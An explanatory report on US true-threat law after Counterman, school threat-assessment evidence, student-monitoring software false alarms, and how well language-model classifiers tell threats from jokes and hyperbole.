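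Sotomayor also worried about whose speech would be misread. A teenager might send violent song lyrics to a classmate without grasping how they would look to an adult. Jurors judge angry language by the norms they know, and she cited research on rap music to argue that racial and cultural stereotypes can affect how dangerous speech seems. This is probably the best argument for considering the speaker's state of mind. If jurors applying the "reasonable person" standard make mistakes, those mistakes will fall more heavily on people who talk differently from them, and those people need a chance to explain what they thought they were saying.

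Sotomayor was less convincing about Charles Evers, the civil rights leader who told a crowd that boycott breakers would get their necks broken. She wrote that *Claiborne Hardware*, the decision protecting his speech, "would have come out the other way" under a recklessness rule. Evers surely realised that some listeners might be frightened, but his recklessness would matter only if the words counted as a threat in context, and the Ninth Circuit judges who looked back at the speech called it hyperbole.

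Her more practical objection was that recklessness can mean awareness of quite a small risk, which in other areas of law "need not come anywhere close to a likelihood". She suggested that courts borrow the stricter version from defamation law and ask whether the speaker was highly aware that his statement was probably threatening. Under that test, Dan would be guilty if he thought "Mark will probably take this the wrong way", but perhaps not if he thought "I suppose he could".

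Barrett rejected this in a dissent that Thomas joined, arguing that a threat is equally harmful and equally lacking in value whatever its author had in mind. Colorado (2023) had said much the same in its brief. Barrett thought the objective test already protected jokes and political rhetoric, because it covers only statements that a reasonable listener who knows the whole context would take to express an intent to commit unlawful violence. That context includes the speaker's tone, the audience, the medium and the rest of the exchange.

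In theory, this answers most of Sotomayor's examples. A reasonable listener who knew the teenager was quoting a song would not be alarmed. But if the jury gets the context wrong, speakers under Barrett's test can't defend themselves by showing that they meant no harm.

### The speaker who cannot see it

According to Popehat's *True Threats And American Cultural Gulfs*, Counterman is mentally ill, and both sides argued over what that should mean. Suppose a man believes that a singer is secretly his girlfriend and blocks him only because her manager makes her. He messages her for two years, and one night he writes "I'll be waiting at your door with the knife". He thinks this is a private joke between them, but she moves house.

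Barrett would let a jury convict him, since any reasonable person in the singer's place would be terrified. The majority would require an acquittal if the jury believed that he never saw the risk. So would Sotomayor, who requires at least recklessness for stalking. If he had sent only the one message, she would apply a higher standard, but the result would be the same because he lacks even the awareness that recklessness requires. Whether he can be convicted therefore depends on whether the law requires any awareness of the risk.

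But delusions usually leave more of a person's understanding intact than this. A man can be convinced that a woman loves him and still realise that a message about a knife may scare her. Her blocking him is evidence that he knew his messages were unwelcome, though he may have explained that away by blaming the manager. Jurors have to work out what he understood about the knife message, and they can't do that from a diagnosis alone.

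Barrett named two other speakers who benefit from the majority's rule. A devious one can pretend he did not realise how he sounded, and a lucky one may leave no evidence of what he was thinking. Both raise a problem of proof that juries face in most criminal trials. The deluded man is a harder case because he may be telling the truth. He is less to blame than reckless Dan but may well be more dangerous. Norton cites the law professor Mary Anne Franks, who argues that stalkers' sincere belief that their attention is welcome makes them more dangerous to their victims.

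If the purpose is to punish, the majority has the stronger argument about him, because prison is a strange response to a man who thought he was sharing a joke. If the purpose is to protect the singer, his state of mind hardly matters, and a court could order him to stay away without finding him guilty of anything. Sotomayor also pointed out that stalking laws can cover repeated, unwanted contact regardless of its content, even repeatedly calling someone and hanging up.

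Brusie would go further, requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge for an isolated statement but applying an objective test to repeated or sustained contact. This fits the deluded man better than any of the justices' positions, because it would protect him from prison for one bizarre message but not for two years of them. But the proposed test for repeated contact, whether a reasonable person would consider it "an intrusion or interference with daily life", might also cover a resident who emails the same councillor every day about a broken streetlight. Brusie sensibly declines to set a number of messages, because stalkers would stop just short of it, so the resident would have to rely largely on prosecutors deciding not to charge him.

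### What courts have done with the rule

Counterman won a new trial in June 2024. The Colorado Court of Appeals called the evidence of his recklessness strong but could not be sure that a properly instructed jury would have convicted him, because the trial judge had kept his state of mind out of the case. Colorado's new model instruction tells jurors in such cases that they must find the defendant "consciously disregarded a substantial risk" that others would view his communications as threatening violence. Jurors reading that sentence could easily overlook whether the words were a threat at all. The Denver district attorney's office, which files more than 300 stalking and harassment cases a year, wrote its own version requiring jurors to find a true threat as well, according to Colorado Politics (2024).

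Other states have had to correct their jury instructions too. *Massachusetts Supreme Court Vacates Threat-Based Conviction on First Amendment Grounds* (Rutherford) reports that the state's highest court vacated a man's conviction because the jury had not been told to look for recklessness. In *State of Washington v. Turner Lee Calloway* (March 2026), Justice Madsen upheld Washington's harassment statute but found that the trial judge had given the jury a negligence standard.

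The Washington case shows that the speaker's awareness may matter little when the words are blunt. A woman testified that Turner Calloway, a friend of about ten years, had phoned her all day saying he was on his way to kill her. She handed her phone to a sheriff's deputy, who identified himself. According to the deputy, Calloway said that he was outside her house and was going to kill her. Someone who says that to a police officer almost certainly knows how it sounds, and Calloway's defence was that he never said it. Even so, the court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction could have affected the verdict.

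Federal courts have mostly argued about wording. In *United States v. Anthony Unocic* (2025), Eighth Circuit judges criticised an instruction for using the word "carelessly" to define recklessness, because a reckless speaker is "not merely careless". In *United States v. Bedell* (2025), the Second Circuit said a conviction under the statute used against Elonis requires purpose or knowledge, as well as words that a reasonable recipient would find threatening. It acknowledged in a footnote that recklessness might now be enough. *Counterman* sets recklessness as the constitutional minimum, but a legislature can require more.

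The prosecution of James Comey, a former FBI director, may test how much more than recklessness prosecutors must prove. Comey posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells arranged to read "8647". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Donald Trump is the 47th president. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, notes that prosecutors must show both that a reasonable observer would see the post as a threat to Trump's life and that Comey understood it as one. The charges require that he acted "knowingly and willfully", a higher standard than recklessness.

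PBS's *Comey appears in court in Trump threat case* reports that Comey said he assumed the numbers were a political message and took the post down once he saw that some people read it as a call to violence. If that is true, he learned of the risk only after posting. The Justice Department's *The United States' Response in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment* argues that a jury, not the judge, should decide whether the post was a true threat. Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026) reports that by late September 2026 the judge had moved the trial to 2027 without ruling on Comey's motions to dismiss. A month later, in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, Lawfare's Molly Roberts (2026) called the prosecution's case comical but thought it might well reach a jury.

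The wider effects of *Counterman* have been smaller than many scholars expected. In the first empirical study of these effects, *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, Birnholtz and Kugler (2026) found no federal conviction overturned because of the decision and little change to federal jury instructions. Some federal judges have cited the decision as a reason to admit damaging evidence of a defendant's intent. Some state courts have vacated convictions, but none has struck down a stalking or harassment statute. Cases that prosecutors quietly dropped don't appear in court rulings, so the harm to victims could be greater than these findings suggest.

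Birnholtz and Kugler are more worried about protective orders, the civil orders that require someone to stay away from a person he has frightened. Most states that have considered the question do not apply *Counterman* to these orders, but a minority have extended the recklessness standard to civil cases. If that standard spreads to protective orders, the man who thinks the singer is his girlfriend could avoid both prison and a protective order because he had no idea he was frightening her.

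## How often do threatening words come before violence?

None of the legal tests depends on whether the speaker will carry out the threat. A court can convict a man who only wanted to frighten somebody. The law on threats does not cover a man who buys a gun, learns his colleague's shifts and tells no one, but police, schools and employers still need to find him. They use threat assessment, which means judging from a person's behaviour as well as their words whether they are moving towards violence.

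The US Secret Service pioneered the method, which is based on the distinction between making a threat and posing one. The creditor who bluffs about Friday makes a threat but doesn't pose one. The man learning the shifts poses a threat without making one, as did most of the 83 attackers and near-attackers of public figures in the Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project.

Fein and Vossekuil therefore tell investigators to look for the preparation an attack requires. An assassin has to choose a target, find out where they will be, get a weapon and think about security. The idea usually took weeks, months or years to develop, which gave other people time to notice. Criminal records were little help, since few of the 83 had been arrested for violent crimes. More than half had been through a major upheaval, such as a loss or a rejection, in the year before.

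### Telling someone other than the target

Fein and Vossekuil's guide includes the example of a woman whose flat is covered in posters of a film actor. She tells a neighbour that she and the actor "will both be dead in a week". A man who once came to fix her toilet hears about the remark, reads that the actor is due in town and calls the police.

Threat assessors call such a remark leakage, which means revealing a plan or intention to someone other than the target, or writing it down. About two-thirds of the 83 had done this. Many had also been in contact with mental health professionals at some point, but few told those professionals about the attack they were considering. People use chatbots as both diaries and counsellors, so it is hard to say whether users considering an attack will disclose it to a chatbot or withhold it.

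Leakage seems to be at least as common among school attackers. The Safe School Initiative, published by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education in 2002, examined 37 attacks by 41 current or recent students between 1974 and 2000. About one in six attackers had threatened a target directly. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, had known beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning something.

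Later counts vary. The Secret Service's 2019 follow-up study found that 83% of attackers had given some warning of their intent, according to Good Morning America. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, found leaks in 19 of 35 active-shooter events at schools, nine of them online. The studies probably differ partly because they counted different things as leaks. Investigators also review what an attacker said after a shooting has happened, when a remark his friends had ignored can start to look like a warning.

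All these studies begin with attackers, but an AI company that finds threatening talk needs to know what share of people who talk that way go on to attack, which is much smaller. A national report cited in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions* (Cornell and Lovegrove, 2012) counted 20,260 threats of attack with a weapon and 461,910 threats of attack without one in US public schools in the 2007–08 school year. The Safe School Initiative's 41 attackers were spread over about 25 years, fewer than two a year. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but recorded weapon threats outnumber attackers by more than ten thousand to one a year.

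Even those records leave out most threats. In a survey of 3,756 high school students that Cornell and Lovegrove also cite, 12% said someone had threatened them at school in the past 30 days, but the school heard about only 26% of the threats.

### Sorting threats at school

Under "zero tolerance" policies, many schools suspended every student who made a threat, though schools cannot treat half a million threats a year as planned attacks. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, developed an alternative with colleagues in 2001. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) divides threats into transient ones, which are jokes or expressions of anger or frustration with no real intent to harm anyone, and substantive ones, which carry a continuing risk of harm.

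His examples show that wording is a poor guide to how serious a threat is. A student who shouts "I'm gonna kill you" during a game has made a transient threat, while one who says "I'll get you next time" after a fight and refuses mediation has probably made a substantive one. A classifier that scored the two sentences by how violent they sound would rank the transient threat as more serious.

A school team, typically an administrator, a police officer assigned to the school and a mental health professional, works through five steps:

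1. The team interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words. If nobody expressed or showed an intent to harm, there was no threat.
2. It asks whether the student was joking or letting off steam. If a convincing explanation, retraction or apology settles the matter, the threat is transient and the case ends there, perhaps with some counselling.
3. If not, the threat is substantive. The team warns the intended victim and the parents, takes precautions and tries to resolve the conflict. A threat to hit or fight someone counts as "serious" and goes no further.
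4. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon counts as "very serious". A mental health professional sees the student, police look for evidence of planning, and the team writes a safety plan. The school may suspend the student for a few days in the meantime.
5. The team carries out the plan, stays in touch with the student and changes the plan if it isn't working.

Jordan School District's *Threat Assessment and Response Protocol* (2021), which uses these steps, counts words as a threat even if the target never learns of them, so it covers leakage. It excludes "an obvious joke that worries no one". When the student's intent is unclear, staff must treat the threat as substantive. That rule is sensible when the immediate result is a call to two sets of parents, but it would be much harsher if the result were an arrest.

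The second step depends on asking the student what he meant, which a classifier reading a stored message can't do. A chatbot can ask, but a user with a real plan may lie, as a student could.

Cornell, Allen and Fan tested the guidelines in a randomised trial, which Cornell and Lovegrove describe. One school district put 20 of its 40 schools through the training and made the other 20 wait a year. During that year, schools identified 201 students who had made threats, 100 in the trained schools and 101 in the others.

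| What happened to students who made threats | Trained schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Received counselling | 56% | 25% |
| School met the parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Moved to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

After adjusting for the severity of the threat and for the students' sex, race and school level, the researchers found that students in trained schools had about a third the odds of a long suspension. These are large differences, but the training discourages suspension and encourages counselling, so the trial partly measured whether staff did what they had been taught. It could not show whether the guidelines prevent violence, because only seven of the 201 students carried out their threats, too few to compare the groups.

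Evidence from outside the trial is less consistent. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of what happens to students after a threat assessment, cites a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools in which greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. Much of the favourable research comes from Cornell's group, which developed the guidelines.

### How many threats lead to an attack

Newer studies follow students after a threat, which makes them more useful here than studies of attackers. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Maeng and Huang, 2026) found that an attack followed in 1,533 of 14,126 Florida cases (10.9%). *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), by an overlapping team, found almost the same rate in five states, with 234 attacks in 2,349 cases (10.0%).

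These studies define "attack" broadly, which helps explain why the rate is as high as one in ten when so many of the threats were jokes. Daviess reports that 57 of the 234 attacks in the five-state cases were averted. Of the 177 that went ahead, 102 injured nobody and seven caused serious injury. Florida recorded 38 serious injuries. In both samples, about one assessed threat in 350 ended with somebody badly hurt.

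The teams' judgements did predict which students would attack. Across the two studies, attacks followed 7% to 8% of transient threats and roughly 20% to 33% of substantive ones. In the five-state study, the reported odds of an attack were about 20 times higher for serious threats than for non-serious ones, presumably after statistical adjustment, but the raw rates differ only three- to fivefold. In Florida, traits such as being in high school or receiving free school meals raised the odds of an attack less than twofold, far less than a substantive rating did.

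Neither study shows what would have happened without intervention. Schools warned victims and supervised students after the most worrying threats, which probably prevented some attacks, so the risk without intervention may have been higher. On the other hand, schools never assess most threats students make, and those are probably milder on average.

Older studies give rates from zero to 17%, and these rates depend heavily on how an attack is defined and how carefully researchers look for one. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* describes the first field test of the guidelines, in which principals reported that none of 188 threats had been carried out. A later study of 844 Virginia cases found attempts in 2.5%.

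Trained people also disagree about how to classify threats. When raters in the Virginia study classified 148 written case summaries as transient or substantive, they agreed on 70%. Their kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The summaries gave them far more context than a single message would, so an AI company should not expect human labels for "real threat" to be much more consistent.

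Wrongly classing a threat as "transient" can lead to deaths. In 2013 a student at a Denver-area high school killed another student and himself after the school's team had rated him a "low-level risk". Daviess notes that the attacker had a significant history of threatening behaviour, that the assessment left out some of the available information, and that the safety plan included too little follow-up.

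### Ten plans in ten million conversations

School teams assess students who have already worried someone. Software that reads every conversation covers far more people, a larger share of them harmless, so even very accurate software can raise many false alarms.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations, and in 10 of them the user has a real plan to attack someone. That is the base rate, one in a million. A classifier catches 99% of the real plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It will catch 9.9 plans on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that it was right to flag, is

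9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

or about one in a thousand. Now suppose reviewers look at every flagged conversation, keeping 95% of the real plans and only 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real plans | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| Kept after review | 9.4 | about 100 | about 9% |

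These inputs are illustrative, and no company has published actual figures for them. The assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% is also a tenth of the 1% at which Anthropic tested its self-assessment method. At 1%, the classifier would raise about 100,000 false alarms.

Catching more of the real plans barely improves precision. Even if a classifier caught all 10, only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be correct, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless conversations. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 1%. A base rate ten times as high would have the same effect, which is one reason to look more closely at users who have already given some other sign of planning violence, rather than make the classifier more sensitive for everyone.

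The review stage removes most of the false alarms, but reading 10,000 alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Reviewers may also be less accurate than in the example. Conversations that the classifier wrongly flags probably look more like real plans than ordinary conversations do, and some of them will mislead reviewers for the same reason. If reviewers kept 5% of the false alarms instead of 1%, precision after review would fall from about 9% to about 2%.

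Whether 9% is good enough depends on the response. If the chatbot asks each of the 109 or so remaining users what is going on, it bothers about a hundred people who had no plan to reach nine dangerous ones, which seems well worth it. If the company reports all of them to the police, officers will also go to the homes of those hundred people.

### Software that reads pupils' accounts

Schools have used something like this system for years. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that roughly 1,500 US school districts use software from Gaggle, which scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six mentioned a second review by people. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, including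 outside school. Two offered crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. In *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Gaggle's monitoring software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

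Officials did not dismiss more than a third of Gaggle's alerts, a share several hundred times higher than the share of correct alerts from the classifier in the example. Most of that difference probably arises because Gaggle flags signs of self-harm and nudity as well as violence, and unhappy teenagers are far more common than people planning attacks. Some of the alerts that officials did not dismiss may also have concerned something quite minor. The Lawrence figures therefore don't show how often Gaggle was right about threats to other people, and they leave out any threats it missed.

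A false alarm can do serious harm once the police are involved. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting on her school account with friends, who had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she is not. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The monitoring software Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her mother, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

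Naming a day usually makes a threat sound more serious, but she named Thursday only because her friend had asked about it. Five minutes of talking with the girl and her friends would probably have been enough to class the remark as transient. The school could still have dealt with it as an ugly joke.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the software is meant to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". He has a point, because it was a Tennessee law passed that year, not the software, that required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. But a company that sells alerts to schools in Tennessee can foresee that they will have to report some of those alerts to the police.

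Police also arrest people over doubtful threats that no school software found. Researchers including David Riedman, who founded a database of US school shootings, collected 1,000 threats of school shootings from news reports between 2018 and 2022. K-12 Dive reports that 28.9% proved genuine, 31.5% were jokes or hoaxes, and the rest were unclear. Where the outcome was known, police had arrested the person in 63.7% of cases, usually on a felony charge. Journalists probably cover threats more often when they end in an arrest, so the true arrest rate is likely to be lower.

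Social media companies can set off the same chain of events. Lurye describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

Other alerts lead to involuntary hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 such cases, about one for every seven alerts. State law allows authorities to order a psychiatric examination of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Some of those children may have been in real danger, but the published figures do not separate them from children whom the software or the adults misread. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

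Schools and vendors say the alerts have also prevented harm. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a school board member there defended it as a trade "for the greater good". Lightspeed, a competitor, says its software helps understaffed schools notice bullying, self-harm, violence and abuse early. At least some of this is probably true, given how many attackers leak their plans and how much pupils write on school accounts. But nobody can tell how many of the flagged pupils would have hurt themselves or someone else, or how many a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway.

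Better records would help, but Lurye found that companies don't disclose their false-alarm rates, so outsiders depend on schools that track the alerts. Current and former students in Lawrence are suing the district over the monitoring, which they call unconstitutional surveillance. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over a public records request, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). The district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees, according to Schneider's *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026), and the case over the surveillance itself continues.

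## How well do AI systems separate figures of speech from threats?

Language models are good at detecting violent words but much worse at judging whether the writer means them. In published tests, they flag jokes and quotations that contain alarming language and miss comments that only imply hostility. Real classifiers are therefore unlikely to match the hypothetical one that caught 99% of planned attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Few of the tests measure how well models distinguish threats from jokes, so the size of the gap is unknown.

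### From a written definition to a flag

To build a threat classifier, someone first writes a definition of "threat", and people use it to label thousands of example texts. Engineers then train a model on the labelled examples, or put the definition into the prompt of a general-purpose language model and use the examples mainly to test it. The model scores each new text, and the company chooses a cut-off above which it treats the text as a threat.

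If a news site reports that a man starved his dogs and a reader comments, "He deserves to be shot," whether a labeller marks the comment as violent depends on the labelling instructions. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes 30,000 labelled posts from Reddit, the social network Parler and a forum for incels, men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners. In this dataset, a post counts as violent only if it contains a threat or use of force and is highly likely to result in harm. The reader has not threatened to do anything, so a labeller would probably not mark the comment as violent.

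*Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024) used GPT-4 to label posts from an incel forum under several differently worded instructions. One version counts any post that endorses a past act of violence or proposes a future one. A reader's comment that a man should be violently harmed would probably count under that wording. A US court would probably not consider the comment a threat, because the reader gives an opinion about what should happen to the man and expresses no intention to do it.

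All of these labellers could understand the comment perfectly and agree about what the reader meant. A model trained on their labels will reproduce whichever rule they were told to follow, and will score well for doing so. The rule about likely harm adds a difficulty, because labellers must predict what will happen as well as interpret the words.

The cut-off can mislead people too. Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity" (roughly, rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion) and for narrower attributes, including "threat". At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw is closing it at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw defined each attribute in a single sentence,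 and the software scores texts without their context, so "I'm going to kill him" gets the same score whoever wrote it and whatever came before.

Many researchers counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.7 or more. Jigsaw scaled the scores to a test set in which half the texts were toxic, so this cutoff does not mean that 70% of the texts that reach it are toxic. On a site where toxic comments are rare, the share would be much smaller.

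The same cut-off can work fairly well where toxic language is common. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (Rizwan, Deb and colleagues, 2025) applied it to transcripts of US political podcasts. GPT-4o agreed that 86% of the flagged passages it checked were toxic, and two human annotators judged 86 out of a sample of 100 to be toxic, vulgar or attacking. Both checks covered only flagged passages, so the figures don't measure how much toxic language Perspective missed.

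### How much the definition matters

In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) describe a system that picks out violent video clips for a security operator. They had a language model read each line of transcribed speech with its neighbours and mark the threats. Their first definition of a threat included giving orders, and the model marked 715 lines, many of them ordinary commands in film dialogue. When they limited the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129.

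The change of wording removed more than 80% of the flags, but that doesn't show that 129 was the right number. "Get in the car" is an order, and it may also be a threat of violence if the speaker is holding a knife. Anyone who writes a definition that excludes orders needs to decide how to treat that case.

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) studied prompts improved by an automated process, in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for another and software kept the versions that scored well. The second model's task was to label Civil Comments, a large collection of online reader comments, for toxicity, threats, insults, obscenity and attacks on identity. One of the resulting prompts includes an instruction not to infer a threat from anger, condemnation or "saying someone deserves to suffer". Its example is a comment that a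 man "deserves to suffer and no jury would deny him that", labeled toxic but not a threat. Under the same rule, the comment by the reader who wanted the dog owner shot would probably not count as a threat.

The rule is sensible, but there is little evidence that it helped. Prompts optimised in the same way raised the F1 score of the small model Gemma 2 2B from 0.28 to 0.61. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1. But this scoring depended on the order in which the model listed its labels. When the researchers ignored the order, the original prompt already scored 0.61 and the optimised ones 0.66, so most of the gain came from learning the answer format. Measurements inside the model also suggested that it drew mainly on the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, and much less on the definitions in between.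 A company that writes a careful rule about threats should therefore test whether adding it changes the model's answers.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) contains a more detailed rubric for threats that a chatbot makes to its user. Demands backed by a consequence count as threats, as does veiled menace such as "it would be a shame if...". The rubric excludes firm refusals, warnings that the chatbot will end the conversation if the insults continue, and scam messages that the chatbot quotes to warn the user. A rubric for users' threats could also list both what counts and what doesn't, because labellers are most likely to make mistakes on cases that only resemble threats.

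### What the test sets leave out

High scores on threat detection can come from easy comparisons. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) trained Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2, three open models of about 7 billion parameters each. They had 915 threatening texts, 606 from a hate-speech dataset and 309 from a corpus of threatening English. They made six datasets by combining these with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless texts from either of two sources, and kept a tenth of each dataset for testing.

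On the two balanced datasets, the best models reached F1 scores of 93% and 96%. With 5,000 harmless texts, the best scores were 84% and 90%. These are good results for small models that are now old. But the researchers drew the harmless texts at random from material labelled as not hateful, and they describe no set of jokes or exaggerations. Although some of the texts may have been jokes by chance, the test could not show whether a model would treat a woman's remark that she wants to kill her brother over some leftovers as harmless.

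Results from a much simpler method suggest that the choice of harmless texts matters a lot. A program that looked only at which words a text contained scored 72% on one of the datasets with 5,000 harmless texts and 56% on the other. In the harder dataset, the harmless texts came from the same hate-speech collection as most of the threats, so the two kinds probably resembled each other more. If many of the harmless texts had been hyperbole, such as people saying they would kill their brothers, the scores would presumably have been lower still.

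In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) instead tested how models would themselves respond to provocation. They used ten short descriptions of everyday conflicts from a questionnaire designed for people. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as characters from six racial or ethnic groups, three ages and six US counties, for a total of 1,080 prompts per model. Given ten responses ranging from ignoring the other person to hitting him, the models consistently chose the most passive.

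Myers and Gao then looked at the probabilities that five of the models assigned to prewritten responses. A violent response was the most probable in 13% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, but in 77% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The models also gave violence a lower probability for 15-year-old characters than for older ones, the opposite of what criminologists would expect.

They advise violence-prevention programmes not to use language models to detect violence for now. That may be good advice, but these results only weakly support it. The models had no threats or jokes to tell apart, and a model that finds a punch plausible in a role-play might still recognise threats well.

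Older datasets also have gaps. Civil Comments includes a "threat" label, but, as in most such collections, people judged each comment as a piece of text, without considering the relationship between speaker and target. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes Latent Hatred, a dataset of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. It has separate classes for "threatening" and "irony", but both are classes of hate speech, so a model trained on it would learn to treat irony as a form of hate and would learn little about friends who exaggerate.

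Researchers have mostly studied hyperbole separately. *Enhancing Hyperbole and Metaphor Detection with Their Bidirectional Dynamic Interaction* (2025) tested Llama models of different sizes on four datasets and found that larger ones were better at spotting exaggeration and metaphor. This is encouraging for today's much larger models, but a hyperbole detector alone would not be enough. Rizwan and colleagues found more hyperbole and metaphor in the most toxic podcast passages than in the talk around them. People exaggerate when they are furious as well as when they joke, so a figure of speech is only weak evidence that a remark is harmless.

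### Violent words and hostile intent

In the most useful recent test, models judge the same text by different standards. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) describe three criteria in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. One covers offensive wording, but excludes mild, joking or quoted uses unless they are severe, repeated or dominate the text. Another is whether the author has a harmful aim, rather than reporting or criticising one. The third is whether the text itself contains usable instructions for causing harm.

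The table gives results for wording and intent on 20,000 texts from Civil Comments. Accuracy is the share of all texts the model labelled correctly.

| Model | Wording: recall | Wording: accuracy | Intent: recall | Intent: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 57% | 25% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 63% | 33% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 58% | 62% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 61% | 52% | 75% |

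When judging wording, the models flagged nearly all the texts they should have, but also a great many others, including mild, joking and quoted language. When judging intent, the two strongest models had the highest accuracy but missed at least two-thirds of the hostile comments. Few of the comments were hostile, so a model that rarely flagged any would usually be right. A company that looked only at accuracy would choose Gemini for detecting intent, even though it missed three-quarters of the hostile comments.

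The results varied a lot with the material. On a dataset that OpenAI built for moderation, all four models found 80% to 90% of the texts with harmful intent. On real conversations between users and chatbots, GPT-5.2 found 73% and Gemini only 16%.

The models also often failed to separate intent from instructions. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" suggests a harmful aim and contains no instructions, but Llama marked it as unsafe on both criteria. In the chatbot conversations where the two criteria called for different labels, Llama got both right only 6% of the time and GPT-5.2 17%. A single "unsafe" label is therefore a poor guide for a company that has to judge the user and the text separately.

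These figures need some caution. The "correct" labels came from a formula applied to scores that GPT-4.1 gave each text. In a check on 200 examples, the majority of five human annotators agreed with the formula on intent 84% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The criteria also cover all harmful content, not only threats, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models that may do better. Still, the models made both kinds of error that matter for threats, and moving the cut-off would mostly reduce one kind while increasing the other.

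Veiled language and slang make the task harder. In *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 messages that express suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress indirectly, mostly from sources in Singapore. They labelled "Work is killing me today" as harmless. Specialists who advised them pointed to young people's coded terms, such as "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. A classifier that looked for violent words would flag the complaint about work and miss "sewer slide". The benchmark does not cover threats to others, but people can disguise those in the same way. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* used GPT-4 to label the incel posts and instructed it to watch for the forum's slang, which helps only with terms somebody already knows.

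### Errors that fall on some speakers more than others

The best-documented case is African American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarise research in which moderation systems flagged the dialect disproportionately, even when nothing else in the text indicated the writer's race. Hartmann and colleagues report the same problem with Jigsaw's Perspective, which also tended to flag slurs reclaimed by the people they target. In one of Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

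Part of the cause is probably that models see little African American English in training. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts its share at between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Some developers also used Perspective to filter toxic text from their training data, which removed a disproportionate amount of the dialect. Newer models still seem to treat it as something to correct. All six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) favoured standard American English overall. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of them preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A model that assigns low probability to a speaker's grammar may well misjudge the speaker's tone too, although the researchers did not test that.

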